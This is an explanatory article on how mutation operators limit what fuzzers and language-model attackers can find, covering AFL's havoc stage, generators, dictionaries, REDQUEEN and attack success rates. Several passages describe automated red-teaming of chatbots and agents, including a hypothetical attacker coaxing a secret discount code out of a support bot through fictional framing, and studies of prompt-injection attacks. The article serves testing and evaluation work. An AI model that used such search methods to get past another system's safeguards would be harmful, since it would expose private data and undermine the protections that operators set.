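# How the mutation operator limits what automated attackers can discover

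## Automated attackers and the mutation operator

An automated attacker is a program that searches for inputs on which another system fails. Software testers have used them since the late 1980s to find crashes. Since 2022, researchers have also used language models as attackers, to find prompts that make a chatbot insult its user, leak private data or follow a stranger's instructions. Most of these programs take an input, alter it, run the target system on the result, and continue from the alterations that looked useful. The mutation operator is the rule for altering the input, such as flipping one bit in a file or having a language model rewrite a paragraph. A search can only find failures whose inputs its operator produces, so readers need to know the operator to interpret a report that no failures were found.

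Fuzzing means running software on very many generated or altered inputs. It is named after fuzz, a small program that printed random characters. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) describe in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* how they wrote fuzz after line noise during a storm crashed programs that one of them was using over a dial-up connection. They fed its output to 88 standard utilities and crashed 25 to 33% of them on each version of UNIX they tried. Fuzz had no starting inputs and did not use the results of earlier tests. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), the fuzzer that made it standard to use both, came out in November 2013, according to the University of Wisconsin textbook chapter *Coverage Guided Fuzz Testing with AFL++* (2026). It had already found security flaws in image parsers when Zalewski (2014) formally announced it the next August in *(kind of) new tool*.

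*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced language models as attackers. One model wrote questions for a chatbot, and a classifier picked out the offensive replies. Current versions of this approach are far larger. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that the company trained with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs.

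### The search loop

The attacker picks a seed, which is an input it starts from or returns to, and applies the operator to get a new input. It then runs the target on the new input. A judge decides whether the target failed, and a selection rule decides whether the new input joins the seeds or is discarded. *SLOPT* (Koike, Katsura and colleagues, 2022) uses "seed" and "mutation operator" in this sense for fuzzers. *Mutation Analysis* (Gopinath, Görz and Groce, 2022) defines "mutation operator" differently for the neighbouring field of mutation analysis, where the operator plants small faults in the program and leaves the input alone.

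Zalewski's blog post *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014) describes running the loop on a real JPEG parser. He gave AFL a single seed, a text file containing the word "hello", which the parser rejected. Within about a millisecond, AFL tried changing the first byte to the value that opens every JPEG. The parser printed the same kind of rejection but took a slightly different path through its code, so AFL kept the file as a new seed. From that seed, AFL soon found the correct second byte, and the parser instead reported that the picture ended too early. After several hundred million runs, about six hours on an eight-core machine, AFL produced its first valid image, a blank grey strip 3 pixels wide and 784 tall.

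Coverage, meaning the parts of a program's code that the inputs tried so far have executed, kept the search moving. AFL records coverage as edges, or jumps from one block of code to the next, and keeps an input that produces a new edge or a markedly different count for an old one. *Technical Details*, a description of AFL's internals still included with its successor AFL++, compares this method with blind mutation on GNU patch. Starting from a dummy text file, blind mutation reached 265 edges and AFL reached 2,597 in a comparable number of cycles.

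In a second, hypothetical example of the loop, a shop's support chatbot has a discount code and instructions to keep it private. The seed is a plain request for the code. The attacker model reads the request, perhaps along with a note on how the last attempt went, and writes a new version, such as one that sets the request inside a piece of fiction. The chatbot answers, and the judge, here a classifier or another language model, decides whether the answer leaked the code. If the chatbot flatly refuses, the new version is discarded. If the chatbot reveals that the code is a kind of fruit, a judge that gives graded scores would rate the answer above a refusal, and the new version becomes a seed for the next round.

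Perez and colleagues ran a simple form of this loop. They sampled half a million questions from the attacker model, and the classifier labelled the replies to 3.7% of them as offensive. They then put five of those questions in the attacker's prompt as examples, favouring the ones with the highest classifier scores, and sampled again. The new questions led to offensive replies more often and were about as varied as the old ones.

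A fuzzer typically recognises a failure by a crash or a hang, and uses coverage to decide which inputs to keep. Both signals are incomplete. Miller and colleagues called their failure criterion "a coarse notion of correctness", and Gopinath and colleagues point out that adequate coverage is necessary but not sufficient for finding every bug. An attacker that sees only a chatbot's replies has no code coverage, so it usually has to use the judge's score both to recognise failures and to decide what to keep. If the judge can't detect some kind of harm, the search neither reports that harm nor moves towards it.

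### The operator as a distribution

A mutation operator usually gives different results when applied to the same input twice, so it is naturally described as a probability distribution q(x′ | x), the chance that it turns the old input x into the new input x′. In AFL++, this distribution comes from a menu of 32 small edits, each with a fixed chance of selection (Kitsios, Böhme and Bacchelli, 2025, *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing*). A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so q(x′ | x) is the product of the chances of each token in x′, given the attacker's instructions, the old input and the tokens so far. Changing the instructions changes the distribution. Strictly speaking, the attacker's prompt is therefore part of the operator, and two teams that use the same model with different prompts are running different searches.

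Let p be the total probability, in one application of the operator to a given seed, of all the inputs that would expose some failure. One try misses with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, N of them all miss with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of finding the failure at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1 in 100,000 and the budget N is 10,000 tries, the chance that every try misses is 0.99999 to the power 10,000, or about 0.905, which leaves a 9.5% chance of success. About nine in ten searches of that size would find no failure even though the target has one. An even chance of finding it takes about 69,000 tries, and a 95% chance takes about 300,000. With a better operator that raises p to 1 in 1,000, the original 10,000 tries would find the failure more than 99.99% of the time.

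The reach of an operator is the set of inputs it is likely to produce at least once from a given seed within a given budget. If "likely" means a better than even chance, then a budget of 10,000 tries puts within reach any input with a probability above roughly 1 in 14,400 per try.

The formula assumes that p is constant, but p changes in a search that keeps its discoveries. For example, if we simplify by assuming that the operator always writes random values in the right place, getting both bytes of the JPEG header right at once takes 65,536 tries on average. Getting one right, keeping it, and then getting the other takes an average of 256 tries for each byte, or 512 in total. This reduction depends entirely on the parser behaving differently when only one byte is right, because otherwise the selection rule has no basis for keeping the input.

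### Three ways to miss a failure

Some inputs have probability zero because the mutation operator can never produce them. Bit flips, for example, never change the length of a file. AFL++ reports that an experiment with AFL's random editing stages turned off, which left only steps of this kind, had to start from a valid file. Sampling from a language model also rules out some inputs, though less obviously. Perez and colleagues sampled each token from the smallest group of candidates that together held 95% of the probability, a common setting that keeps the text fluent. This meant the model could never generate a question that needed a token outside that group at some step. When p = 0, the formula gives 0 for every N, so only a different operator, seed or sampling rule helps, not more attempts.

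Other inputs are possible but far too rare. Zalewski's example is a parser that compares part of the file header with a fourteen-character password in a single operation. Fourteen random bytes match with a probability of about 1 in 5 × 10^33. The comparison also fails in the same way for thirteen correct characters as for none, so AFL gets none of the feedback on partial matches that made the JPEG header easy. For similar reasons, Zalewski expected AFL to have much less luck generating PNG images than JPEGs. With an attacker model, the rare inputs are more likely to be those about a particular subject than those containing a particular string of bytes. Perez and colleagues warn that a biased attacker favors some topics and groups of people over others, and they generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly to compensate. More tries do help here, at the rate the formula gives.

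The remaining misses happen when the search discards an input that the operator did produce. AFL discards an input that adds no new edge or count, even if its overall path through the program was unique. It also cuts off runs that take more than about five times the normal time, on the reasoning that a 1% gain in coverage isn't worth a hundredfold delay. The search then loses everything it might have derived from the discarded input. A chatbot attacker that keeps only outright successes loses its near misses in the same way. A judge that wrongly marks a harmful answer as harmless is worse, because the search then discards a failure it had already found. Neither a bigger budget nor a richer operator reliably fixes a bad selection rule. The easiest check is to store the discarded inputs and have a second judge, or a person, read a sample.

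### What a success rate leaves out

Results for language models usually come as an attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attacked goals, that the judge counts as successful. The choice of denominator can change the figure greatly. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a Google system for testing AI agents, divides by the number of tests. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) counts a scenario as broken if any attempt at it works, and its longest runs allow 529 attempts. By the formula above, an attack that works one time in a hundred would break 99.5% of scenarios if it had 529 independent tries at each. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such rates measure a system's safety at all.

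Even with the denominator settled, the success rate is a poor measure of how many kinds of attack an attacker can find. Suppose attackers A and B each make 1,000 attempts on the same chatbot and succeed 400 times, a rate of 40%. All of A's successes belong to one attack family (a group of attacks that share a strategy), fictional framing. B's successes come from ten families, including fictional framing, with 40 from each. Now the developer trains the chatbot until fictional framing no longer works, and nothing else changes. A's rate drops to zero, so a developer who tested only with A would think the problem was solved, but B still succeeds 36% of the time.

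A is an extreme case of mode collapse, in which a generator's output concentrates on a few of the forms it could produce. He and colleagues measure mode collapse with normalised entropy, which is −Σ p_k ln p_k divided by ln K, where p_k is the share of successes in category k and K is the number of categories. It is 0 when all successes fall in one category and 1 when they are spread evenly across all K, so over the ten families A scores 0 and B scores 1.

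Real attackers show the same split. ASPIRE has one component that looks for new kinds of vulnerability and another that refines promising ones. Run alone, the exploring component succeeded in 40.0% of tests and found 81 distinct vulnerabilities, while the refining component succeeded in 45.5% and found 24. AutoPI tests prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. When Damianakis and Psounis had it refine one strong seed, it broke 67.0% of scenarios using 20 of the 34 techniques in their catalogue. With the same number of attempts, a sweep through the whole catalogue broke 42.9% but used 31 techniques. The counts of vulnerabilities and techniques depend on how the categories were defined, and in AutoPI a language model assigned the labels. Still, the gaps are wide enough that I don't expect relabelling to close them.

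Rewarding an attacker for success alone tends to push it towards A's end of the scale. When Perez and colleagues trained their attacker by reinforcement learning, its success rate rose from 3.7% to over 40%, but 78% of its questions then contained the word "invisible". In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other in three runs. The attacker's first-try success against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, while the average distance between its attacks on the same goal fell to about 62% of its starting value. The decline was not steady, and in two of the runs variety rose at first. Methods such as Rainbow Teaming, which stores the best attack in each of many categories, are designed to prevent this narrowing.

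### Reading "no failures found"

OpenAI reports that its model GPT‑5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections. GPT‑Red is a strong attacker. On scenarios outside its training, it broke an older model in 84% of cases, while human testers did so in 13%. But OpenAI also used GPT‑Red's attacks to train GPT‑5.6. The 0.05% therefore measures resistance to the kinds of input GPT‑Red tends to produce, and we can't infer from it how the model would fare against an attacker that can find other kinds. Perez and colleagues noted the same limit in their own method in 2022. If no test case elicits harm, they wrote, that is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases".

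Automated attackers can differ widely in how often they succeed, as ASPIRE's comparison with two earlier tools, AgentXploit and VeriGrey, shows. Against agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, neither earlier tool succeeded in more than 0.7% of tests in any configuration, although both had done well against older models. ASPIRE succeeded in 54.1% of tests in the same family of test environments. The earlier tools rewrite only the planted text, while the user's request and the attacker's goal stay fixed. ASPIRE also chooses the goal and where to plant the text, and it writes the user's request. Some of the gap may come from ASPIRE settling on easier goals, so the two success rates don't measure skill at the same task. Still, a developer who tested with only the earlier tools would have found almost no successful attacks on an agent that ASPIRE could break about half the time.

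## Choosing the level at which inputs are changed

The earlier tools that ASPIRE outperformed would never have tried a different user request, however long they ran. Every mutation operator has a similar limit, which its designer largely sets by choosing the level at which the operator works. An operator can edit an input's raw bytes. It can edit the structure that the bytes encode, for example by adding a statement to a program. Or it can edit what the input means to the target, for example by making a file declare the wrong length for its contents or giving a chatbot a different reason for a request.

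### The havoc stage

The standard byte-level operator is a stage of AFL called havoc, which AFL++ and many other fuzzers have adopted. The fuzzer takes a seed and decides how many mutants to make from it. In AFL++ this is between 16 and many thousands, according to Kitsios and colleagues. For each mutant, the fuzzer draws a random number of edits, called the stack size, and picks that many at random from a menu, with repeats allowed. It applies them one after another to a copy of the seed and runs the target only on the final result.

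Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *One Fuzzing Strategy to Rule Them All*, divide mutation operators into unit and chunk operators. Unit operators change a bit or a few adjacent bytes by flipping the bit, adding or subtracting a small number, writing a random byte, or writing a value from a fixed list of numbers that tend to trigger bugs. Chunk operators delete, copy, insert or overwrite a whole block. Most fuzzers at the time had 15 operators, and AFL randomly chose a power of two between 2 and 128 as the number of mutations to stack on each input.

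Kitsios and colleagues (2025) list 32 operators for AFL++, 20 unit and 12 chunk, applied in stacks of 2 to 16. Part of the growth comes from finer counting. For example, six of the 32 repeat another operator with the bytes in the opposite order. The totals are only a rough guide, since *ZTaint-Havoc* (Xie, Zhang and She, 2025) lists 37 for version 4.10c of the same fuzzer. The six additions that bring in material from outside the seed probably extend reach the most. Two copy a block from another seed, and four use dictionary entries, which the next section covers.

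Stacking several random edits on one input matters when a failure needs two changes at once and neither change alone produces new coverage. Suppose each edit has a small chance e of making the first change and the same chance of making the second. A stack of 2 edits makes both with probability 2e². A stack of 128 makes both with probability of about 128 × 127 × e², which is 8,128 times as high. But the longer stack also contains 126 other edits, any of which may break the file. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, the file stays intact 28% of the time, and the long stack is still about 2,300 times as likely as the short one to produce an intact file with both changes. If the chance is 10%, the file stays intact about twice in a million tries, and the long stack is roughly 70 times less likely than the short one to produce such a file.

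The best stack size therefore depends on how fragile the input is. When Wu and colleagues fixed the stack size, the best value was 2 for the JPEG tool djpeg, 8 for the network analyser tcpdump and 32 for the PDF tool mutool. They then built a version of havoc that adjusts its choices during the run, which a later section covers along with other schedulers.

The edits in a stack also affect one another. Kitsios and colleagues ran AFL++ on 13 programs with stacks of exactly two edits, and counted the coverage-increasing inputs that each ordered pair of operators produced. For a JSON library, the operators' separate effects explained 63% of the variation in these counts, and adding a term for the particular pair raised this to 85%. For the database SQLite, adding the term raised it only from 35% to 38%. Removing one operator may therefore change how well the others work, by an amount that depends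 on the target.

### Elaborate fuzzers that share one operator

Researchers have combined havoc with neural networks, constraint solvers and many kinds of scheduling. To find out how much havoc itself contributed, Wu and colleagues ran seven fuzzers on 12 programs for 24 hours, five times each. They also ran havoc alone from a single seed. Havoc alone reached 31,126 edges on average, while AFL reached 11,233 and AFL++ 8,725. It reached more edges than AFL on all 12 programs, though only 12% more on the photo tool jhead.

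Most of the difference came from how long each fuzzer spent in havoc. AFL spent 0.94 of its 24 hours there and AFL++ spent 0.79 hours. AFL spent the rest of its time on its main strategy, a systematic series of edits such as flipping every bit in turn. Wu and colleagues then made six of the fuzzers alternate between an hour of their own strategy and an hour of havoc, so that each spent 12 hours in havoc. All six covered between 30,163 and 32,633 edges, and the standard deviation between fuzzers fell from 8,879 to 819. They also covered much the same code. When the team compared havoc alone with each of the other fuzzers, only 13 to 26% of the combined edges were covered by only one of the two.

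The first comparison puts AFL at a disadvantage because its slow systematic stage was switched on. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The Havoc Paradox in Generator-Based Fuzzing (Registered Report)*, describe turning that stage off as standard best practice. The equal-time result is harder to dismiss. Although the designs differ greatly, most of the measured gap between them reflected how long each one ran the same operator. A fair comparison of two attackers should give any shared operator equal time in both.

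Running several fuzzers that rely on havoc also adds less assurance than you would expect from the number of tools, because most of them are likely to miss a failure that havoc's mutations can't trigger. The same should be true of chatbot attackers that use different search code but the same language model and similar prompts.

Other kinds of operator found some things that havoc missed. QSYM, which also solves the conditions along a program path to compute an input that takes a new branch, covered 11% more edges than havoc alone. Much of that lead came from extra computing power, since QSYM ran three threads, and AFL slightly overtook it when given two extra threads of havoc. But QSYM's edges overlapped least with havoc's, followed closely by those of the two fuzzers that use neural networks. Havoc found 243 of the 256 distinct crashes in the study, and the fuzzers' own strategies found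 the other 13.

### Where the edits land

Xie and colleagues found that havoc changes some parts of a file more often than others, even though it picks positions at random. They applied the havoc stage of AFL++ 100,000 times to one seed for each of ten programs. The positions where edits started were close to uniformly distributed, apart from a drop near the end of the file, where long blocks no longer fit. For most programs, however, the distribution of the bytes that ended up different had a pronounced peak, typically with more changes in the middle of the file and fewer at the ends.

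Some mutation operators overwrite a block by choosing its length first and then a position where it fits. This changes bytes near the start of a file less often than bytes in the middle. In a 10-byte file, a 4-byte block can start in seven positions, all equally likely. Only one of them covers the first byte, while four cover the fifth, so the first byte is overwritten a quarter as often. Many formats keep their header at the start of the file, where one byte can determine which part of the parser runs.

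When Xie and colleagues looked only at mutants that differed from the seed in at most five bytes, the distribution became nearly flat. They had counted only mutants that took the same path through the program as the seed. That filter would exclude many changes to bytes that control the path, so it may explain some of the original unevenness.

The number of edits is also a poor guide to how much a file changes. Mutants of one 38,139-byte seed differed from it at an average of 10,238 positions, but their average edit distance from it (the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one file into the other) was only 36. Insertions and deletions would explain the gap, since they shift every byte after them. One such edit can completely break a file whose format locates its contents by position.

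Uneven editing can improve coverage. Xie and colleagues' tool uses the first half of its mutants to find which bytes influence the program's branches, then makes more edits to those bytes. Over 24 hours, it covered 2.97% more edges than AFL++ on one benchmark and 6.12% more on another. In a separate test, they clustered the starting positions around an arbitrary point, and ordinary AFL++ covered 4.69% more than this version. Havoc's accidental peak is more like the arbitrary cluster, though they did not measure how much it reduces coverage.

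### Grammars and generators

Byte edits work poorly on programs that require well-formed input. In *Semantic Fuzzing with Zest*, Padhye, Lemieux and colleagues (2018) divide the work of such programs into a syntactic stage, which parses the raw input, and a semantic stage, which checks the parsed result and runs the core logic. Most random byte edits to a JavaScript file cause a syntax error, so a fuzzer that uses them to test a compiler seldom gets past the parser.

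A mutation operator can get inputs past the parser by following a grammar, which is a set of rules for building legal inputs. For example, it can replace one expression in a program with another that the rules allow. Zest introduced a second method, the parametric generator. A programmer writes a generator, an ordinary function that builds an input by making random choices, such as how many functions a test program should have. Zest then replaces the source of randomness with a stored string of bytes, so that the same string always gives the same input. The fuzzer applies its usual byte edits to the string, and the generator turns every edited string into a well-formed input.

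The drawback is that the fuzzer can never try an input that the generator cannot write. A generator that always closes its brackets will never expose a bug in how the parser handles a missing one. A generator also misses every legal feature that its author left out. *Low-Cost and Comprehensive Non-textual Input Fuzzing with LLM-Synthesized Input Generators* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TIFF images with LZW compression, which two existing fuzzers cannot produce because their grammars have no rules for LZW.

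Their own tool, G²Fuzz, combines two levels. A language model writes Python generators for particular features of a format, which took three lines of code in the LZW case, and AFL++ then edits the resulting files byte by byte. G²Fuzz did better than AFL++ alone on most of the programs in three benchmarks. Using GPT-3.5 cost less than $0.20 per 24-hour run, because G²Fuzz calls the model only when AFL++ stops finding new code. But when Zhang and colleagues asked a model for 100 JPEG generators that were as diverse as possible, many of the images were repeats.

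A generator may produce some of its possible outputs far more often than others. The blog post *Helping Generative Fuzzers Avoid Looking Only Where the Light is Good* treats a generator as a decision tree whose leaves are the possible outputs. Suppose the first choice is a coin toss, with a single output on one branch and 1,000 equally likely outputs on the other. The single output then comes up half the time, and each of the others once in 2,000 tries on average. Sampling uniformly from a list of all the leaves would fix this, but large trees have too many leaves to list. Favouring the larger branches works only if the programmer knows their sizes.

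### Small edits with large effects

Zest works best if a small edit to the byte string causes a small change in the generated input. Li and colleagues show how this can fail with a generator for binary trees, in which every node holds a number and may have a left and a right child. The generator reads one byte to decide whether a node has a left child and, if so, builds that child and everything below it. It then does the same for the right child, and finally reads the node's number.

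In an example from Li and colleagues, a string of 12 bytes gives a tree with four nodes. Changing the fifth byte alters the number in one node. Changing the first byte removes the root's left child, and the generator then reads the bytes that used to describe that child as instructions for the rest of the tree. The new tree has only two nodes, and the last six bytes go unused. They call this the havoc effect.

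Researchers tested fuzzers on two small functions that both reach an error when a tree's root has no children. One function checks the left child first, and the other checks the right child first. The researchers gave each fuzzer a million tries at each function and repeated the test 1,000 times. Zest always found the error in the left-first function but found it in only 79% of repetitions in the right-first one. In that function, Zest can save a tree with no right child as progress, but a one-byte edit that removes the left child also changes which byte determines whether the tree has a right child. A variant called EI stores each byte with the place in the generator that used it, so it can remove the left child without affecting the right. EI found both errors every time.

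In Closure, a JavaScript compiler, EI also reached a piece of code that Zest missed, because Zest could not add a statement to a function without destroying a later call to that function. But in 20 runs of 24 hours, EI covered an average of 24,252 branches and Zest 24,203, a difference that is not statistically significant.

Large changes sometimes seemed to help. On two JSON parsers, they were more common among the inputs that Zest saved for their new coverage than among its inputs overall. On Closure, the saved inputs tended to be closer to their parents. These results are preliminary, but they make sense if a large change to a JSON file breaks little that matters, while later statements in the programs given to Closure depend on earlier ones. A generator-based attacker probably needs both large and small changes, with more small ones when parts of the input depend on each other.

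Some edits had no effect. The tree generator checks only whether a byte is odd or even, so changing 00 to 02 produces the same tree. These duplicates waste tries, and EI produced a much smaller share of them than Zest did.

### Generators written by agents

A good generator used to require a programmer who knew the target well. In *Fuzzing with Agents?*, Vikram and Padhye (2026) had coding agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 write the generators instead. Each agent had up to an hour to read the target's source code, write a generator, test it in two-minute fuzzing sessions and revise it. On four of seven Java libraries, generators from at least one of the three agent setups covered significantly more branches than human-written generators from earlier research. The average cost per generator was between $7.54 and $12.84, depending on the setup.

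Vikram also compared Zest's mutation and feedback with purely random choices on every generator. For the human-written generators, mutation and feedback raised coverage by 40% on average, and the gain was significant on all seven libraries. For the agents' generators, the average change was between −0.1% and +2.0% and was never significant. Much of the 40% comes from one library, Commons Compress, where the human-written generator produced random bytes and mutation and feedback raised coverage by 229%. The average gain on the other six was under 10%.

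The agents' result could mean that their generators already produce nearly everything that mutation would find. For Commons Compress, the generators wrote valid headers, checksums and compression tables from the start, which left little to discover. The result could also mean that a generator is so narrow that no edit to its random choices reaches new code. One agent's generator for ChocoPy, a typed subset of Python, made every method return a constant, which guaranteed correct types but excluded every method that returns a more complex expression. Comparing coverage with and without mutation doesn't distinguish these cases, so a tester has to read the generator.

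The agents did worst when they worked at the wrong level, as they did with BCEL, a library that reads compiled Java files and includes functions for building valid ones. The human-written generator used those functions, but the agents wrote the files as raw bytes. These files often failed early in the parser, and the agents' coverage was 54% lower than the human-written generator's. Newer models may well avoid this mistake, but it is easy to check for by counting how many generated inputs get past the parser.

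### When the model does not carry out the change

Using a language model to carry out a mutation gives the operator another way to fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5* (Kozyreva and Hoque, 2026) tested software that verifies digital signatures in the PKCS#1 v1.5 format. The team wrote a grammar for the format with 20 rules and eight constraints, such as a minimum amount of padding. Thirteen operators altered the grammar itself, ten by changing its rules or values and three by changing its constraints. For each of 1,500 altered grammars, the model GPT-5-nano wrote a script that generated 20 test inputs, and the team ran these inputs on 48 implementations.

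The tests reproduced 10 of 13 known kinds of violation, including all five that could let an attacker forge a signature, and found one new discrepancy. None of these findings came from the three constraint operators, which remove a constraint, reverse its comparisons or swap parts of two constraints, although each operator appeared in 191 to 235 of the altered grammars. A reader who saw only the list of operators and the results would conclude that changing constraints is useless.

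Kozyreva and Hoque attribute the zeros to the model. Although 99.8% of the scripts ran, only 17.5% faithfully implemented the altered grammar. For instance, reversing the padding constraint should have produced inputs with too little padding. Earlier work had shown that some implementations accept such inputs. The model either ignored the reversed constraint or failed to reconcile it with the required total length.

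The model is probably not the only cause of these failures. About 29% of the scripts departed from self-contradictory grammars, which no programmer could have implemented in full. Scripts for grammars with only constraint changes were faithful 30.3% of the time, more often than scripts for most kinds of rule change, but they still found nothing.

The failures were hard to see from outside, because nearly all the unfaithful scripts produced inputs of varying length and appeared to work. If the model carries out a requested change in only a fraction f of its attempts, the chance of success per try in the previous section's formula falls from p to f × p. A log that records only the operator's name can show thousands of tries at a change that the target never received. Kozyreva and Hoque suggest checking each test input against the altered grammar before using it. Where no program can do that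 check, a person can estimate f from a sample of each operator's outputs. The study used one small model and one format, so its figure of 17.5% can't be used to estimate f elsewhere.

### Matching the level to the target

For an image decoder or another program that reads a binary format, byte-level havoc is the mutation method to start with. It is fast, needs no knowledge of the format and produces the damaged files that parsers tend to mishandle. Its main weakness is that it misses legal features that none of the seeds contain, but a few generated files can supply them, as in G²Fuzz.

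A generator is worth using for compilers, databases and other targets that reject most malformed input, now that an agent can write one for about ten dollars. Part of the budget should still go to running havoc on the raw files, because the generator will never produce the broken inputs that test the parser. If security depends on rules that link different parts of the input, as in a signature format, the attacker also needs operators that work on the input's meaning and break one rule at a time, with a program to confirm that each input breaks the intended rule.

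A chatbot accepts almost any text, so valid input is easy to produce. Random byte edits mostly give misspellings of the same request, and a grammar covers only the phrasings its author thought of. The most important changes are to meaning, such as who appears to be asking and why, and a language model is the most practical operator for making them. The builder should measure f early, because a model that refuses to write some kinds of attack, or keeps returning to a familiar one, will leave gaps that are not visible in the log. If the chatbot can also open files or call tools, the software behind those tools needs its own byte-level and structure-level tests.

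## Supplying seeds and dictionaries

An operator can work at the right level and still fail to produce one exact value that the program checks for. The photo tool jhead has a branch that runs only if four bytes of the file spell "8BIM", a marker that Photoshop writes into JPEG files. *Tumbling Down the Rabbit Hole* (Wu, Xiang et al., 2024) uses this check to show how such values block a fuzzer. jhead compares all four bytes at once, so a file with three correct bytes takes the same path as a file with none, and the fuzzer discards it.

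### The cost of one exact value

A four-byte marker has 256⁴ possible values, or about 4.3 billion. An operator that always writes four random bytes in the right place therefore needs about 4.3 billion tries on average to match it. At 1,000 tries a second, that takes about 50 days.

A dictionary is a list of ready-made fragments that an operator can insert whole. Suppose a fuzzer has a dictionary of 50 entries, including "8BIM", and uses the inserting operator in 4% of its tries, choosing evenly among the entries and 1,000 positions in the file. The chance of success per try is 0.04 × 1/50 × 1/1,000, or 8 in 10 million. The search takes 1.25 million tries on average, or 21 minutes, and reaches a 95% chance of success in about an hour.

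This comparison favors the random operator because it gives it the correct position. If the operator also had to choose among 1,000 positions and ran in only 4% of tries, it would need about 3,400 years.

The calculation assumes that each try makes one edit, that only one position works, and that the seed is otherwise valid and stays valid when four bytes are added. The last assumption often fails, so AFL++ has operators that overwrite a block with a dictionary entry as well as operators that insert one. Kitsios and colleagues list one operator of each kind for the user's dictionary and one of each for entries the fuzzer collects automatically. They report selection chances of 2% to 4.3% for AFL++'s operators, so 4% is plausible for a single operator.

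The most important assumption is that partial matches give no feedback. If jhead compared the bytes one at a time, the random operator could build up the marker byte by byte, as AFL built the JPEG header. It would need 1,024 tries, or about a second, if the position were still given, and the dictionary would be slower.

Irrelevant entries also have a cost. With 5,000 entries instead of 50, the same search takes 35 hours.

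### Where the entries come from

The simplest way to get dictionary entries is to have someone who knows the format list its keywords and markers. AFL can also collect entries automatically. It flips the bytes of a seed in turn and uses the changes in coverage to identify tokens in the seed. According to AFL's documentation, this works for some parsers but isn't nearly as good as a supplied list. The method also can't find a marker that none of the seeds contain.

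Another source is the target's own code, where values that the program compares with its input usually appear as constants. *FuzzingDriver* (2022) presents a tool that extracts strings, constants and keywords from source code. Its dictionaries led to significantly higher coverage than Google's, but their effect on the number of bugs found remained an open question. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a system for finding software flaws, prompts a language model to list the values the code compares. For each input, it uses only the entries for functions the input has reached, and it reserves a small share of its attempts for ordinary random edits.

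Reading the code misses values that the program computes as it runs. *REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) gets these by observing comparisons during execution. In its example, a program checks whether the first eight bytes of its input are "MAGICHDR". Random guessing at 1,000 tries a second would take more than 500 million years to find them. REDQUEEN runs the program once on the seed "TestSeedInput", records both sides of each comparison, and sees "TestSeed" compared with "MAGICHDR". It then replaces "TestSeed" with "MAGICHDR" in the seed and runs the program on the result. It also tries the neighbouring values, in case the check is "less than" rather than "equal to", and a few common encodings, such as a number written in decimal digits.

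The method has trouble when the observed value occurs in many places. A small file-system image consists mostly of zeros, so a comparison involving zero could refer to any of more than 60,000 positions. REDQUEEN therefore first randomizes as many bytes as it can without changing the path through the program. The observed value then usually occurs in very few places. REDQUEEN also puts strings that the program passes to functions into a dictionary for that one seed, and the havoc stage uses this dictionary.

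REDQUEEN found all but two of the 2,265 listed bugs planted in the LAVA-M programs. The test suits the method well because LAVA-M's bugs sit behind comparisons with fixed values, but Aschermann and colleagues also used REDQUEEN to find 65 new bugs in real software, ten of them in Linux file-system drivers. REDQUEEN can also get past checksums, which no fixed list can supply because the right value depends on the rest of the file. It patches the program so the check always passes, then repairs the checksum in any input worth keeping and confirms the result on the unpatched program.

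AFL++ later adopted the method under the name CmpLog. *Improving AFL++ CmpLog* (2022) describes its main addition, a shared table that holds the values from the last 256 executions of every comparison.

### How much a dictionary adds

Wu, Xiang and colleagues ran four fuzzers on 21 programs, with and without dictionaries, five times each for 24 hours. FuzzingDriver generated all the dictionaries, so the results don't depend on anyone's knowledge of a format. The dictionaries raised average coverage by 7.9 to 10.9%. AFL's coverage rose from 4,626 edges to 5,094, slightly more than the 5,067 covered by the constraint-solving fuzzer QSYM.

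The effect varied widely between programs, with six of the 21 accounting for 70% of AFL's gain. Coverage rose from 156 edges to 801 on jhead and from 887 to 2,092 on the image library libpng. The libpng result fits Zalewski's expectation that AFL would have difficulty generating PNG files from scratch. AFL gained only three edges on the JSON parser jsoncpp and lost 34 on the XML tool xmlwf. AFL++ lost 381 edges on the binary-file tool nm, about 7% of its total, presumably because time spent on useless entries left less time for other edits.

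The same team then tested whether the dictionaries fell short because their constants were not relevant to the seed being mutated. They sampled 268 equality checks that other methods had passed but fuzzing with dictionaries had not, and gave each seed the constants from the checks it was failing. AFL++ passed 251 of them within three hours. Their own fuzzer, CDFuzz, builds such a dictionary for every seed automatically. It covered an average of 6,033 edges, 18.4% more than AFL with one dictionary for the whole program, and found 37 previously unknown bugs, 30 of which none of the other fuzzers found in the time allowed. Collecting the constants took about ten seconds per program.

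The REDQUEEN method did less well in this comparison than in the original tests. As part of AFL++, it averaged 4,963 edges, against 4,749 for AFL++ alone and 5,195 for AFL++ with a dictionary. On the tool readelf, it spent 21 of the 24 hours on comparisons and got only 21.5% of its edges from them. In the 271 failed checks that the team examined, REDQUEEN had recorded the right constant but could not work out which bytes to replace. A builder with access to the source code should therefore start with extracted constants, preferably sorted by seed, and put a time limit on the comparison stage. Without source code, observed comparisons are the better option.

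### Choosing seeds

A good seed contains many such values, already in the right places, but researchers often say little about their seeds. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) surveyed 32 papers on fuzzing, nine of which said only that their seeds were valid. It also compared AFL with a simplified version of AFL on the video tool FFmpeg. The simplified version found significantly more crashes when both started from generated video files. Fuzzers may rank differently when they start from other seeds.

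Testers usually collect many files and then discard those that add no coverage, because redundant files slow the search. *Peeling Off the Cocoon* (Qian, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can discard useful seeds. Its toy program checks the letters of "hello" one after another and crashes if all five match. The seeds "abcde", "jello" and the empty string all fail at the first letter, so they have the same coverage. AFL's selection tool keeps the empty string because it is the smallest, and discards "jello", which is one letter away from causing the crash.

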